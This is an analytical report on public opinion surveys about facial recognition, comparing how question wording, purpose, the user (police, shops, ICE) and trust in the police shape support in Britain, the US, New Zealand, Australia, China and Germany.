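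In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, support for the Chinese Communist Party exceeded 90% when researchers asked directly and was between 50% and 70% in list experiments. Other studies have found much smaller gaps. Nobody appears to have run a list experiment on facial recognition, so any correction to Chinese polls on the subject would be a guess.

### How far apart can two polls be?

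These results support a rough rule about two polls on the same use of facial recognition, in the same country, at around the same time.

| How the questions differ | Likely gap from wording | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided information beforehand | 3 to 4 points | National Policing Institute |
| One phrase | 8 to 16 points | Castro's public safety condition; "your"; terrorism; court approval |
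| Several phrases at once | 20 to 25 points | The May 2006 polls; Pew's 2013 experiment |

A gap of less than 10 points between two such polls is therefore no evidence that opinion differs or has changed. Wording alone could also explain a gap of 10 to 25 points, so it is worth comparing the questions before looking for other causes. If the gap is more than 25 points, the polls probably asked about different uses of facial recognition or counted different answers as support, as the two Harris surveys of September 2001 did. These ranges don't include sampling error, which is usually 4 or 5 points for polls of about 1,000 people.

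The middle row is the least certain for facial recognition, because all its split-sample evidence is about phone calls, emails and credit cards. The rule also applies only to comparisons between polls that asked different questions. When a question is repeated word for word, a 7-point change can reflect a real shift in opinion, even though a 7-point difference between two pollsters usually doesn't.

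## Which uses do people accept, and which do they refuse?

Opinion varies far more between uses of facial recognition than between wordings of a question. In a British survey from July 2019, respondents ticked the purposes for which they would permit the technology. 

Criminal investigations by the police were ticked by 70% of them, and assessing the personality and mood of job applicants by 4%. Everyone saw the same list, so differences in wording between polls can't explain this gap.

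That survey and one Pew ran a month earlier are still the best starting points, because each asked its respondents about both police and commercial uses.

### Police, landlords, employers and advertisers

Pew Research Center surveyed 4,272 American adults in June 2019 through its probability panel, with a margin of error of 1.9 points. It asked how far people trusted three groups to use facial recognition responsibly. Of those surveyed, 56% trusted the police at least somewhat, 36% trusted technology companies and 18% trusted advertisers. Only 17% trusted the police "a great deal", compared with 5% for technology companies and 2% for advertisers.

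Pew also asked whether four uses were acceptable.

| Use | Acceptable | Not acceptable | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police assessing security threats in public places | 59% | 15% | 13% |
| Landlords tracking who enters or leaves a building | 36% | 34% | 15% |
| Employers tracking staff attendance | 30% | 41% | 15% |
| Advertisers seeing how people respond to public displays | 15% | 54% | 16% |

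Most of the remainder are the 13% who had never heard of facial recognition. Among those who had, about 68% accepted the police use.

Among people aged 65 and over, 76% accepted the police use, compared with 42% of those under 30. But only 24% of the younger group called it unacceptable, and the rest were unsure or hadn't heard of the technology.

The usual finding that Americans trust the police with facial recognition far more than technology companies holds much more strongly for white Americans than for Black Americans. Among white adults, 27% distrusted the police with it and 55% distrusted technology companies. Among Black adults, 34% distrusted the police and 34% distrusted technology companies.

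### Trains, schools, shops and job interviews

The British survey is *Beyond face value* (2019), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. YouGov interviewed 4,109 people aged 16 and over online. Respondents first read a short description of the technology, including that it sometimes makes mistakes.

Besides the list of purposes, the survey described particular uses and asked people to rate their comfort with each from 1 to 10. The Institute counted scores from 1 to 5 as uncomfortable.

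| Scenario | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| Police searching crime-scene footage for suspects and witnesses | 29% |
| Public transport identifying every passenger to charge the fare | 61% |
| Schools | 67% |
| Employers analysing job applicants' videos | 76% |
| Supermarkets tracking shoppers | 77% |

The Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology*, the press release from the Institute's funder, described the 61% and 67% as people "opposed" to those uses. That is too strong, because the Institute counted anyone who picked 5 out of 10 as uncomfortable, and some of them may have meant to be neutral. When the survey asked whether the government should ban facial recognition in schools, 40% agreed and 30% disagreed, so support for a ban was below the two-thirds that the press release implies.

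Support also depends on how the question is worded. Forty-nine percent would permit facial recognition in day-to-day policing if there were appropriate safeguards, compared with 70% for criminal investigations. Yet 71% agreed that police should be able to use it in public spaces "provided it helps reduce crime". Respondents to that question had to take a disputed benefit as given, and the question format encourages agreement, so the 49% is the better guide to opinion on everyday use.

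### The British ranking since 2019

Two later surveys covered many of the same uses. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, commissioned an online survey of 3,216 people in February 2025. Face Int, a company with a commercial interest in facial recognition, paid for a June 2026 Opinium poll of 2,000 adults, reported in *UK poll finds strong support for facial recognition* (Tarre, 2026).

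| Use | Ada Lovelace Institute, 2019: would permit | ICO, 2025: comfortable | Opinium, 2026: support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police finding missing people | – | 78% | – |
| Police identifying suspects after a crime | 70% | 77% | – |
| Police finding suspects at large events | – | 72% | – |
| Border control or passport checks | 50% | 71% | 81% |
| Unlocking a phone | 54% | 71% | 67% |
| Identity checks by banks | – | 68% | 71% |
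| Police use in general, or day to day | 49% | 63% | 73% |
| Security in shops | – | – | 54% |
| Schools | 6% (monitoring pupils) | – | 47% |
| Checking the age of people buying alcohol | 17% | – | – |
| Tracking shoppers | 7% | – | – |
| Judging job applicants | 4% | – | – |

Comparisons within a column are more useful than comparisons across columns. The 2019 figures come from a tick-all-that-apply list, and people tend to tick fewer uses on such a list than they would approve if asked about each one separately. The rise from 50% to 81% for airports is therefore weak evidence of a change in opinion. Small differences within a column don't mean much either. The ICO's margin of error is roughly 2 points, so finding missing people and identifying suspects are tied at the top.

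Police uses are spread across the upper half of the table, and some rank lower. In the ICO's survey, 63% were comfortable with police monitoring crowds at protests and 61% with officer-initiated searches. Focus group participants attributed the second figure to their doubts about individual officers. Comfort varied more in *The future of biometric technology for policing and law enforcement* (2024) by CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. Think Digital Partners' *Public wary of private companies using facial recognition data to tackle crime* (2024) reports that 85% were comfortable with police checking identities at the border, around 60% with police looking for suspects in a crowd, and 29% with police using biometric data to judge whether someone was telling the truth.

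Live scanning now has clear majority support in England and Wales when the question describes wanted criminals. In an Ipsos poll of 970 people in February 2026, *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets*, 64% backed government plans to pay for 40 more live facial recognition vans and 17% opposed them. That matches the general support for police use in *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*. But only 54% of those Ipsos polled would feel safer with a van on their own high street.

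School use is the hardest to classify as accepted or refused, because schools can use facial recognition for many purposes. The 6% figure from 2019 was for monitoring pupils' expressions and behaviour. In the ICO's survey, 35% were uncomfortable with children using facial recognition to pay for school lunches. Most American voters approved of its use in schools when Morning Consult polled them in August 2025, perhaps because they were thinking of detecting intruders.

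### Shops

Commercial use is growing fastest in shops, at least in Britain. Sainsbury's planned to expand facial recognition from about 55 shops to 200 by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026). In November 2026 Tesco announced retrospective facial recognition searches across some 3,000 shops, according to *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology.

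Polls for the industry find that most people support using facial recognition against crime. In a YouGov poll of 2,133 people for Facewatch, which supplies Sainsbury's, 65.6% agreed that retailers should be allowed to use it to prevent theft and anti-social behaviour, according to the trade magazine Forecourt Trader. The Harris Poll UK's *Brits demand tougher crackdown as shoplifting surges* found that 77% of 1,000 adults supported using facial recognition and AI to alert staff to repeat offenders. Support was lower in Opinium's poll, at 54%, and its question did not mention offenders.

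By contrast, Big Brother Watch's *Retailers must respect rights of shoppers with use of facial recognition surveillance* (2026) cites a survey in which most British shoppers were uncomfortable with retailers using facial recognition and other AI to prevent shoplifting. Both results can be true, because people can support a measure and dislike being subject to it. The survey also asked about "other AI-based technologies", which may have put some people off.

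Australian polls show the same kind of contradiction. In October 2025, RedBridge polled more than 2,000 shoppers for the Australian Retail Council, a lobby group. It found that 81% supported using facial recognition to identify people who had threatened shop staff with a weapon, and 75% supported it for repeat serious offenders. Researchers at Monash University and the Australian National University ran an independent survey of 2,006 adults in April and May 2024 and found 43.5% support for the technology overall. According to Biometric Update's *Australians support facial recognition for govt use but not in shops*, respondents supported government use but not use in shops and offices. Support was higher in the retail poll because it asked about armed customers, and almost nobody expects to be one.

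Only New Zealand has a repeated poll question on facial recognition in shops. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Research on Privacy Concerns and Use of Personal Information* (2026) reports that 47% of adults were concerned about facial recognition in retail stores in March 2026, up from 41% a year before. That increase exceeds the margin of error on the difference, about 4 points. *New survey released by Privacy Commissioner reveals New Zealanders’ facial recognition concerns* (Dynon, 2024) reports that around half were concerned in 2024, so concern has not risen steadily. Also in 2026, 62% supported more use of surveillance technology to reduce theft from businesses, so at least 9% must have been both concerned about facial recognition in shops and in favour of more surveillance there.

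Recent American evidence is more limited. In March 2026, 79% accepted matching shoppers against a list of violent offenders, but that figure comes from a security camera company's poll. In December 2025, YouGov found that 26% of Americans trusted AI in retail and about a third didn't, but the question was general and mostly covered uses unrelated to faces, such as comparing prices.

### Venues, smart glasses and social media

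Pollsters have barely asked about the newer commercial uses. No pollster in these four countries seems to have asked in 2025 or 2026 about a stadium or concert hall scanning its own customers. The nearest figures are about the police, such as the 72% in the ICO's survey who were comfortable with police using facial recognition to find suspects at large events. Those figures don't show whether people would accept a venue doing the scanning.

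Smart glasses could let one stranger identify another, which would be a new kind of use. In New Zealand's 2026 survey, 40% were concerned about internet-connected wearables such as watches and glasses, the joint lowest of 11 privacy issues, but people may have been picturing a fitness watch. *Would you support or oppose a ban on smart glasses* (2026), a YouGov question put to Britons in December, mentioned built-in cameras and an internet connection but not facial recognition.

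Social media companies do badly wherever pollsters include them. They were the only users of facial recognition without majority approval in Morning Consult's 2025 poll. In New Zealand, 65% were concerned about how these companies manage personal information, compared with 47% for face matching in shops, although the social media question didn't mention faces.

### Are shops still trusted less than the police?

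In Britain they are, but the gap depends heavily on what the shop is doing.

| Survey | Police | Shops | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2019 (Ada Lovelace Institute): uncomfortable | 29% | 77% (tracking customers) | 48 points |
| UK, 2024 (CETaS): trust with biometric systems | 79% | 38% | 41 points |
| UK, 2026 (Opinium): support | 73% | 54% (security) | 19 points |
| New Zealand, 2026 (Privacy Commissioner): concerned | 45% | 47% | 2 points |

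The poll questions changed too much to conclude that public acceptance of facial recognition in British shops has been catching up with acceptance of its use by the police. The 2019 question was about shops tracking customers, and the 2026 question was about shops preventing crime. An American industry survey from 2020 that asked about both found a 15-point gap, close to Opinium's.

The New Zealand gap is too small to count as a difference. Similar levels of trust may explain this, since 31% had high trust in government agencies to handle personal information responsibly and 27% had high trust in New Zealand businesses to do so. For overseas businesses, the figure was 11%.

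### Does a visible benefit explain the ranking?

The most obvious explanation is that people accept facial recognition when they can see its benefits. In *Most Americans Distrust Companies Using Facial Recognition Technology* (Vanian, 2019), Aaron Smith, who ran Pew's 2019 survey, said Americans will give up some privacy if they feel that doing so protects them from terrorism or violent crime. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 80% of those comfortable with the police scenario said one reason was that it benefits the security of society.

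The best evidence comes from comparing different purposes for the same user. In Britain, 7% of people accepted supermarkets using facial recognition to track shoppers and 17% accepted them using it to check the age of people buying alcohol, while support for its use in shop security ranged from 54% to 77% in later polls. Some of that gap comes from the first survey's tick-list format. But only 23% were comfortable with tracking when that survey asked about it separately, so a large difference would probably remain. Views of police use also varied by purpose, with 85% accepting it for border checks and 29% for judging truthfulness.

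Foodstuffs North Island's *New research finds New Zealanders support use of facial recognition* describes a survey that the supermarket group commissioned during a 2024 trial in 25 of its shops. It found that 66% accepted facial recognition in shops even if it did very little to reduce harm from crime. That figure should have been much lower if benefit were all that mattered, but people may have disregarded the "even if" and just said whether they accept facial recognition in shops.

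Only 36% of people in Pew's survey accepted landlords using facial recognition to track who enters their buildings, even though this has an obvious security benefit for residents. That is 23 points fewer than accepted police using it to assess security threats. Part of the gap is probably due to wording, since "tracking" sounds worse than "assessing security threats". The rest suggests that people also care who is using the technology.

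### Does consent explain it?

The polling suggests that consent isn't people's main concern. Both surveys that asked about unlocking a phone found it less popular than police searches for suspects and missing people, by 16 points in 2019 and by 6 or 7 in 2025. People choose to unlock a phone with their face, but nobody agrees to a police search. The ICO also found that 61% put effectiveness ahead of transparency, accepting that the public might not always know when police were using the technology if that improved safety.

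Consent matters more for other uses. In Australia, 90% wanted to know when and where facial recognition was being used on them and to have the chance to consent, according to Monash University's *New survey finds only a quarter of Australians understand facial recognition technology*. ADM+S's *Australians like facial recognition for ID*, an article about the same survey, reports that people preferred one-to-one matching and that 57% supported it for access to government services. But almost everyone will say yes to being asked first, since the question mentions no drawback. When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked whether the public should be able to consent or opt out, only 46% agreed and 28% disagreed, many presumably because they realised that shoplifters would opt out too.

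This is difficult for shops because a watchlist works only if it covers everybody who comes in, so customers can refuse only by shopping elsewhere. When shoppers in New York noticed signs about the technology at Wegmans, a supermarket chain, Biometric Update's *US grocery store chain faces backlash over its use of facial recognition* described their choice as submitting or walking away. Many shoppers don't know they have that choice. In an earlier Australian survey by the consumer group Choice, reported by SBS, more than three in four didn't know that retailers used facial recognition.

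### Does it matter who profits?

Distrust of companies is the most common reason people give for refusing commercial use. Among those uncomfortable with supermarkets tracking shoppers, 70% (about 54% of the whole sample) said they didn't trust the companies to use the technology ethically. Among the 29% uncomfortable with the police scenario, 60% (about 17% of the whole sample) said the same about the police. Respondents chose these reasons from a list, which probably inflates both figures.

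However, people seem to object to companies gaining at their expense rather than to profit itself. In the Opinium poll, 71% supported banks' uses of facial recognition and 67% supported phone makers', close to the 73% for the police. A bank that checks a customer's face protects the customer's money as well as its own, whereas a supermarket that analyses how customers move around the shop benefits itself and gives them more advertising.

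Shop security falls in between, because it protects both staff and stock. If people cared mostly about who gained, they should support protecting staff more than protecting profits. The Australian poll fits this weakly, with 81% supporting facial recognition for people who had threatened staff with a weapon and 75% for repeat serious offenders, a group that included major thieves. Sainsbury's own customer survey points the other way. More than half supported the technology to deter violence and close to two-thirds to identify repeat offenders, according to Biometric Update's *Retailers attempt to bridge disconnect on facial recognition to fight theft*.

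Visible benefit therefore explains most of the ranking, and distrust of companies explains why people in Britain accept facial recognition less from shops than from the police, even when both use it to fight crime. Consent explains the least about police uses, though it could matter a lot for uses that offer the public nothing. These are inferences from surveys that varied the user and the purpose together. A split-sample experiment could separate the two effects by telling half the respondents that the police were running a watchlist of violent offenders at a shop's entrance and the other half that the shop was running it. Nobody appears to have done this, and police and shop uses are becoming harder to tell apart. In July 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* that the company's system would soon alert police about four seconds after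 a flagged person walked into a shop.

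## How far does trust in the agency explain support?

In Pew Research Center's 2019 survey, respondents trusted the police with facial recognition far more than they trusted technology companies or advertisers. But trust in the police varies widely. People who distrust the police are much less likely to support police use of the technology, though a surprising number support it anyway.

### Support by trust in the police

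The best figures come from the Home Office's January 2025 survey, in which 64% supported police use and 11% opposed it. *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* breaks down that support by trust in the police.

| Trust in the police | Respondents | Support police use of facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | 298 | 81% |
| Somewhat | 2,386 | 72% |
| Not very much | 900 | 46% |
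| Not at all | 306 | 30% |

The 51-point gap between the top and bottom rows is far too large to be due to chance, since each group's margin of error is 5 or 6 points. But each group is only about 8% of the sample, and most people trust the police "somewhat".

Knowing how much somebody trusts the police therefore helps only a little in guessing their view. Anyone who guessed that every respondent supported police use would be right about 63 times in 100. Guessing "yes" for people who trust the police and "no" for everyone else would be right about 68 times. (These sums use the unweighted group sizes.)

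The table also gives a rough upper limit on how far greater trust could raise support. Support was about 73% among people who trusted the police completely or somewhat and 42% among the rest. If everyone in the bottom two rows came to trust the police somewhat, and their support rose to match, overall support would rise from 64% to about 73%, and more than a quarter of the public would still not be in favour.

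Distrust does not always turn into opposition either. Even among people who did not trust the police at all, only 39% were opposed, and 31% took neither side. Similarly, the Police Foundation's *New research* (2026) reports that participants in London focus groups in June 2026 were often frustrated with day-to-day policing, but most supported greater use of technology if it was effective, proportionate and accountable.

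### The same police, different uses

The Home Office also asked the same people about four uses of facial recognition.

| Use | Always acceptable | Usually | Sometimes | Never | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective search for a suspect | 36% | 45% | 16% | 1% | 2% |
| Live scanning for vulnerable people | 31% | 35% | 26% | 5% | 4% |
| Live scanning for suspects | 24% | 35% | 29% | 8% | 4% |
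| Officer-initiated search | 17% | 32% | 34% | 11% | 5% |

Retrospective searches were always or usually acceptable to 81% of respondents, and officer-initiated ones to 50%. That 31-point difference is as large as the gap in general support between people who trust the police and people who don't, although the two questions had different answer scales.

Location matters even more. Live scanning was always or usually acceptable to 79% of respondents in a high-crime area, compared with 36% in a low-crime area. Respondents considered both, which may have encouraged them to draw a contrast. In a separate list of locations, 81% ticked airports, 64% protests and 37% residential streets. Trust in the police can't explain any of these differences, because the respondents and the police were the same throughout.

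Trust may matter more for some uses than others. An officer-initiated search depends on one officer's judgement about whom to photograph, so people who trust the police and people who don't probably disagree more about it than about a search of crime-scene footage. The Home Office has published the trust breakdown only for its general question, so nobody can check this yet. Acceptance of officer-initiated searches was 73% for a person who posed a risk of harm and 57% for one who refused to give their details.

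The ICO's 2025 survey lets us compare trust with other beliefs, because it recorded how many people in each group were comfortable with police use of facial recognition.

| Belief | Comfortable, among those who hold it | Comfortable, among those who hold the opposite view | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society benefits from police use | 82% | 11% | 71 points |
| The technology is accurate | 83% | 30% | 53 points |
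| It is a helpful and necessary tool for public safety | 74% | 22% | 52 points |
| Positive view of the police | 81% | 34% | 47 points |
| It does not infringe civil liberties | 80% | 56% | 24 points |

Belief in the benefits has the largest gap, but saying society benefits from police use is close to saying one is comfortable with it. Belief in the technology's accuracy is more independent of comfort, and its gap is about as large as the one for views of the police. More than half of those who thought the technology infringed civil liberties were still comfortable with it (last row), which is perhaps the most surprising result.

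### Trust, legitimacy and privacy

The main academic study of these questions is *Live facial recognition* (2020), by Bradford, Yesberg and colleagues. They analysed a survey of 1,092 Londoners. Just under 60% of respondents found police use of live facial recognition acceptable, according to the London School of Economics press release *Support for increased police powers depends on public trust* (2020). The London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises on policing in the capital, had used the same survey in a 2019 report.

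The study treats trust and legitimacy as separate beliefs. Trust is the expectation that the police will do the right thing. Legitimacy is the belief that they share people's values and use their power properly, and so have a right to decide what is appropriate. Someone could think the police are entitled to run a camera van and still doubt that they will run it well.

Yesberg, Jackson and Bradford (2020) found that concern about privacy was the main factor separating people who accepted live facial recognition from people who rejected it. Trust in the police, and particularly belief in their legitimacy, seemed to reduce that concern. People who trust the police may worry less that officers will misuse the pictures, or they may worry just as much and accept the intrusion anyway. The researchers leave both possibilities open in their summary.

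The London study also found that views of the police predicted acceptance much better than worry about crime did, and it suggests that who uses the technology matters more than what it is for. This is compatible with the evidence that people rank uses mostly by visible benefit, because the study compared people's views of one use, whereas the rankings compare several uses. Trust can do more to explain who supports live scanning, while purpose does more to explain which uses are popular. Worry about crime is also a poor measure of perceived benefit, since a person can be afraid of burglars and think the cameras useless against them.

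*Facial Recognition Technology in Policing* (Miethe, Dudinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found a similar link between trust and privacy in a national sample of American adults. Beliefs about both safety and privacy influenced support, but how much privacy concerns mattered depended on the kind of policing and on the person's trust in the police.

The same pattern appears with other police powers. *Public support for empowering police during the COVID-19 crisis* surveyed 3,201 Londoners between April and June 2020 about extra powers to enforce social distancing. Legitimacy again predicted support, as did procedural justice, the sense that officers treat people fairly. Yesberg and colleagues note the same link for letting police carry firearms. Much of what these studies measure may therefore be a general willingness to give the police more power.

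The simplest estimate of trust's effect on support in London comes from the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC), which surveys residents about the Metropolitan Police. In late 2022, about 80% of Londoners supported the force's use of live facial recognition, but those who disagreed that the force was an organisation they could trust were around 25 points less likely to support it.

### Does trust cause support?

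All of these studies asked people about trust and facial recognition in the same interview, so they can show that trust and support are correlated but not that one causes the other. LSE's headline, that support "depends on public trust", goes further than the data. The study's abstract says only that trust and legitimacy "seem to" alleviate privacy concerns.

A third factor could produce both trust in an agency and support for its use of facial recognition. Older people, for example, are more likely to trust the police and to support facial recognition, perhaps because they are more comfortable with authority in general. Facial recognition could also affect trust, for example if a person stopped after a false match came to distrust the police. And some respondents choose the favourable end of every scale, which makes the answers to any two questions correlate.

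Statistical models can adjust for age and anything else the survey recorded, but not for what it left out. A proper test would change trust for a randomly chosen group of people and keep everything else the same. For instance, a random half of the respondents could first read a true account of misconduct in a police force. All respondents would then read about the same van from that force scanning for the same suspects. The researchers would check that the account had lowered trust and then compare support in the two halves.

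Such an experiment would need a very large sample. In the Home Office survey, support was 31 points higher among people who trust the police than among people who don't. If trust caused all of that gap, lowering the share who trust the police by 10 points would lower support by only about 3 points. The experiment would need about 4,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

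Nobody appears to have run this experiment for facial recognition. The American experiment found little difference between endorsement by a police chief and endorsement by a private body, but it did not vary who used the technology. The evidence on safeguards is no stronger. The ICO found that people became more comfortable with officer-initiated searches once the survey explained the specific legal grounds for them. But the survey had no comparison group without the explanation, so some of the increase could come from asking about more specific situations.

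On 1 October 2025 the BBC broadcast an undercover investigation into officers at Charing Cross police station in London. Trust in the Metropolitan Police fell from between 70% and 75% to around 65% within two weeks, according to weekly results from MOPAC's survey of more than 19,000 Londoners a year, interviewed in their homes (MOPAC, 2026). The programme was about officers' conduct, not cameras, so any fall in support for facial recognition at the same time would be decent evidence that trust matters.

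According to MOPAC's *Public Voice Performance Overview* (2026), 77% of Londoners supported using live facial recognition to identify violent criminals in the year to June 2026, down from 84% the year before. Trust fell from 74% to 70%. Given the 25-point gap in support in 2022 between people who trusted the police and people who didn't, a 4-point fall in trust should reduce support by about 1 point, not 7. Either trust matters more than that gap suggests, or most of the drop had another cause, such as the government's plans for more camera vans. Annual averages can't show which, but comparing weekly results for support and trust might, if MOPAC asked the question about support all year.

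### Race and contact with the police

In the Home Office survey, White respondents were more likely to support police use of facial recognition and Black respondents were more likely to oppose it. People from ethnic minorities were also more likely to say they would avoid an area with live facial recognition. The Home Office cautions that other factors may explain such differences, and lower trust in the police is an obvious possibility.

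The London figures allow a rough test. Distrust of the police lowers support by around 25 points, so if lower trust were the only reason a group was less supportive, its gap in support should be about a quarter of its gap in trust.

| Group | Trust in the police, compared with all Londoners (year to March 2026) | Gap in support that trust would predict | Actual gap in support for live scanning for serious criminals (late 2022) |
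|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −8 points | −2 | −5 |
| Mixed ethnicity | −14 points | −4 | −8 |
| Asian | +6 points | +2 | +7 |
| LGBT+ | −14 points | −4 | −22 |
| Aged 65 and over | +5 points | +1 | +8 |

Every group's support differs from the average in the direction that trust predicts, but by a larger amount. The mismatch is smallest for Black Londoners, whose support for scanning to find people wanted by the courts was only 2 points below average, and largest for LGBT+ Londoners. Even if distrust lowered support by 51 points, the widest gap in the Home Office survey, trust would account for only 7 points of LGBT+ Londoners' 22-point gap from the average. The trust and support figures are three years apart and the smaller groups have wide margins of error, so the last two columns are only a rough guide to scale.

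A single trust question may also miss what matters to people. Black Londoners were 8 points below average on trust but 17 points below on whether the police use stop and search fairly, and a camera that picks people out of a crowd could remind them of being stopped. They may also doubt the software. In the ICO's survey, 34% of Black respondents strongly agreed that facial recognition works less well for some groups and could produce false matches, compared with 15% of White respondents.

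Averages for Black respondents can conceal a large difference between men and women. The ICO found that 70% of Black men were comfortable with police use of facial recognition but only 40% of Black women, while White men and women were almost identical at 65% and 64%. The difference among Black respondents was statistically significant, but some groups in that breakdown had only a few dozen people, so the result should be replicated before anyone tries to explain it.

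Evidence on direct experience of the police is mixed. LSE's summary of the London research reports that bad encounters with officers damage trust far more than good encounters improve it, so people who have dealt with the police should be less supportive on average. Yet the ICO found no significant difference in comfort between people who had reported a crime, people who had been arrested or convicted, and people with no contact. Its categories don't show whether officers treated people well, which is probably what matters.

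### Immigration agents and Mobile Fortify

The most controversial American use of facial recognition is by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an agency that many Americans distrust. Agents of ICE and the border agency use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they stop. The agent photographs the person's face, and the app searches for it in government records. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which catalogues changes in American immigration policy, says people can't refuse and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those that match nobody. ICE had used the app 100,000 times by February 2026.

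No pollster appears to have asked the public about immigration agents scanning people's faces. YouGov's *Immigration, ICE, and Guns* (2026) asked 1,124 Americans in January about ten tactics that immigration agents might use, and face scanning wasn't among them. The closest was asking people on the street for proof of citizenship, which 24% approved of and 67% disapproved of. The interviews began two days after Border Patrol agents shot and killed a man in Minneapolis, so feelings about immigration agents were strong. In a larger Pew Research Center (2026) survey, conducted partly after the shooting, 72% said it was unacceptable for agents to use people's appearance or language as a reason to check their immigration status.

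These results suggest that the app would be unpopular, but they are about stopping people rather than scanning them. Some respondents who oppose street checks might prefer a quick photograph to a demand for a passport. Answers would also depend on how a poll described the app. The Department of Homeland Security told The Independent that the app supports "accurate identity and immigration-status verification", while WIRED reported that it can't verify who people are.

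Another YouGov poll comes closer to isolating the effect of the agency. For *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), YouGov asked 1,003 Americans in June how often technology companies should hand over customers' data when various agencies ask for it. For ICE, 31% said never and 27% said always or usually. For the FBI, the figures were 16% and 35%. Since the same people answered the same question about both agencies, the wording can't explain the gap. But the agencies do different jobs, and respondents may have objected to deportation rather than to ICE.

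Comparing separate polls can make ICE look more popular than the police. In September 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 8,832 adults about ICE using licence-plate data to track undocumented immigrants, and they split 42% to 42%. A year later, about 35% supported police use of plate readers in their own community in the National Policing Institute's survey. Americans are unlikely to prefer that ICE, rather than the police, have the cameras. Naming a purpose probably raised support in the first poll, and the phrase "in your community" probably lowered it in the second.

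The government is now giving local police similar apps for immigration work. One scans a face and displays an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go. In February 2026, 67% of Americans viewed their local police favourably and about a third viewed ICE favourably, according to *Immigration Enforcement, ICE, and Civil Liberties in the Second Trump Administration* (2026), by the non-profit polling organisation PRRI. Support for local police using these apps could therefore depend on whether a poll question mentions only the police or also ICE.

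## How do countries differ?

Pollsters in different countries have mostly written their own questions, but two academic teams asked people in several countries the same questions at about the same time.

### One question in four countries

For *Between security and convenience* (2021), Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel surveyed 6,633 internet users in China, Germany, the UK and the US in August and September 2019. They asked, "In general, do you accept or oppose the use of facial recognition technology?" A Berlin survey firm recruited an opt-in sample of people aged 18 to 65 through offers in more than 100 mobile apps and websites, which rewarded them with vouchers, small payments or extra features. The sample had quotas for age, sex and, in China, region. The results exclude the 8% who had never heard of facial recognition.

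| | China | UK | US | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept it in general | 67% | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| Neither accept nor oppose | 25% | 28% | 28% | 31% |
| Oppose it in general | 9% | 22% | 25% | 31% |
| Accept government use | 51% | 42% | 37% | 38% |
| Accept it if central government runs it | 60% | 47% | 35% | 37% |
| Accept it if private companies run it | 17% | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Accept it if government and companies run it together | 53% | 51% | 48% | 58% |

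The margin of error on the difference between two countries is about 3.5 points, so Britain and the United States are effectively tied in the first row. Germans and Americans are about equally accepting of government use, though Americans are 10 points more accepting in general. Americans are the most accepting of the four on use by private companies, where the Chinese fall to third.

The figures for joint schemes are probably high partly because a partnership sounds reasonable. Kostka and colleagues point out that almost all state surveillance technology already involves a private supplier.

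The World Values Survey, a long-running academic project, also gives this order for government use. It asked whether governments should have the right to keep people under video surveillance in public, and 43% of people in China, 35% in Britain, 26% in Germany and 23% in the United States said "definitely". The question was about cameras in general, but its agreement with the government rows suggests that recruiting through apps didn't create the order.

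### What went with acceptance in each country

The researchers wanted to know how many people accept facial recognition and who they are. Their model combines research on why workers adopt new computer systems, which stresses usefulness, with research that treats surveillance as a trade of privacy for security. Its three groups of factors are a person's background, their experience of facial recognition, and their beliefs about its consequences, usefulness and reliability.

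They estimated the model separately for each country with an ordered logistic regression, which predicts where someone falls on the five-step scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly accept". The results are odds ratios. If someone has an even chance of accepting the technology (odds of 1 to 1), a factor with an odds ratio of 2 raises the odds to 2 to 1, a 67% chance, with everything else in the model held constant. An odds ratio of 1 means the factor has no link to acceptance, and one below 1 means less acceptance.

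| Factor | China | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks it is more reliable than other ID | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Thinks it increases security | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Thinks it increases convenience | More accepting | No clear link | More accepting | More accepting |
| Thinks it violates privacy | Less accepting | Less accepting | Less accepting | Less accepting |
| Thinks it increases surveillance | Less accepting | More accepting | No clear link | No clear link |
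| High income | More accepting | Less accepting (0.59) | More accepting | More accepting |

(The 1.0 for security in China is probably a misprint, since the article describes that link as significant and positive.)

People's beliefs affected whether they accepted facial recognition much more than their background did. Age had a tiny effect in Britain and the United States and none elsewhere, and belonging to an ethnic minority made no significant difference in any country. Germany differed from the other three countries. Richer Germans were less accepting, and convenience, which strongly increased acceptance in the other countries, had no effect. Germans who expected more surveillance were more accepting, perhaps because some of them associated surveillance with safety.

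These odds ratios describe differences between people in the same country, so they can't explain why acceptance is higher in China than in Germany. Testing whether beliefs explain the gap would mean pooling the four samples and checking how much it shrinks when comparing people with the same beliefs. The beliefs are also hard to separate from acceptance, since someone who likes facial recognition will tend to call it reliable too.

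A majority of respondents said facial recognition increases surveillance. The regressions show only that this belief was a poor predictor of who accepted the technology in Britain and the United States, so the article goes too far in concluding that convenience and security, rather than surveillance, are foremost in people's minds.

### Reasons for the gap between China and Germany

In Freie Universität Berlin's *The End of Anonymity?* (2020), a press article about the survey, Kostka attributes China's higher acceptance mainly to familiarity. About 78% of Chinese respondents had knowingly encountered facial recognition, compared with 45% of Germans. Alipay, a Chinese payment service, had recently let customers pay by smiling at a camera. Kostka also mentions a feeling that resisting government surveillance is pointless, and government propaganda that presents the technology as a weapon against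 corruption and leaves out its use against citizens.

(The press article says just under 22% of Germans were opposed. The journal article says 31%, and 22% is its figure for Britain.)

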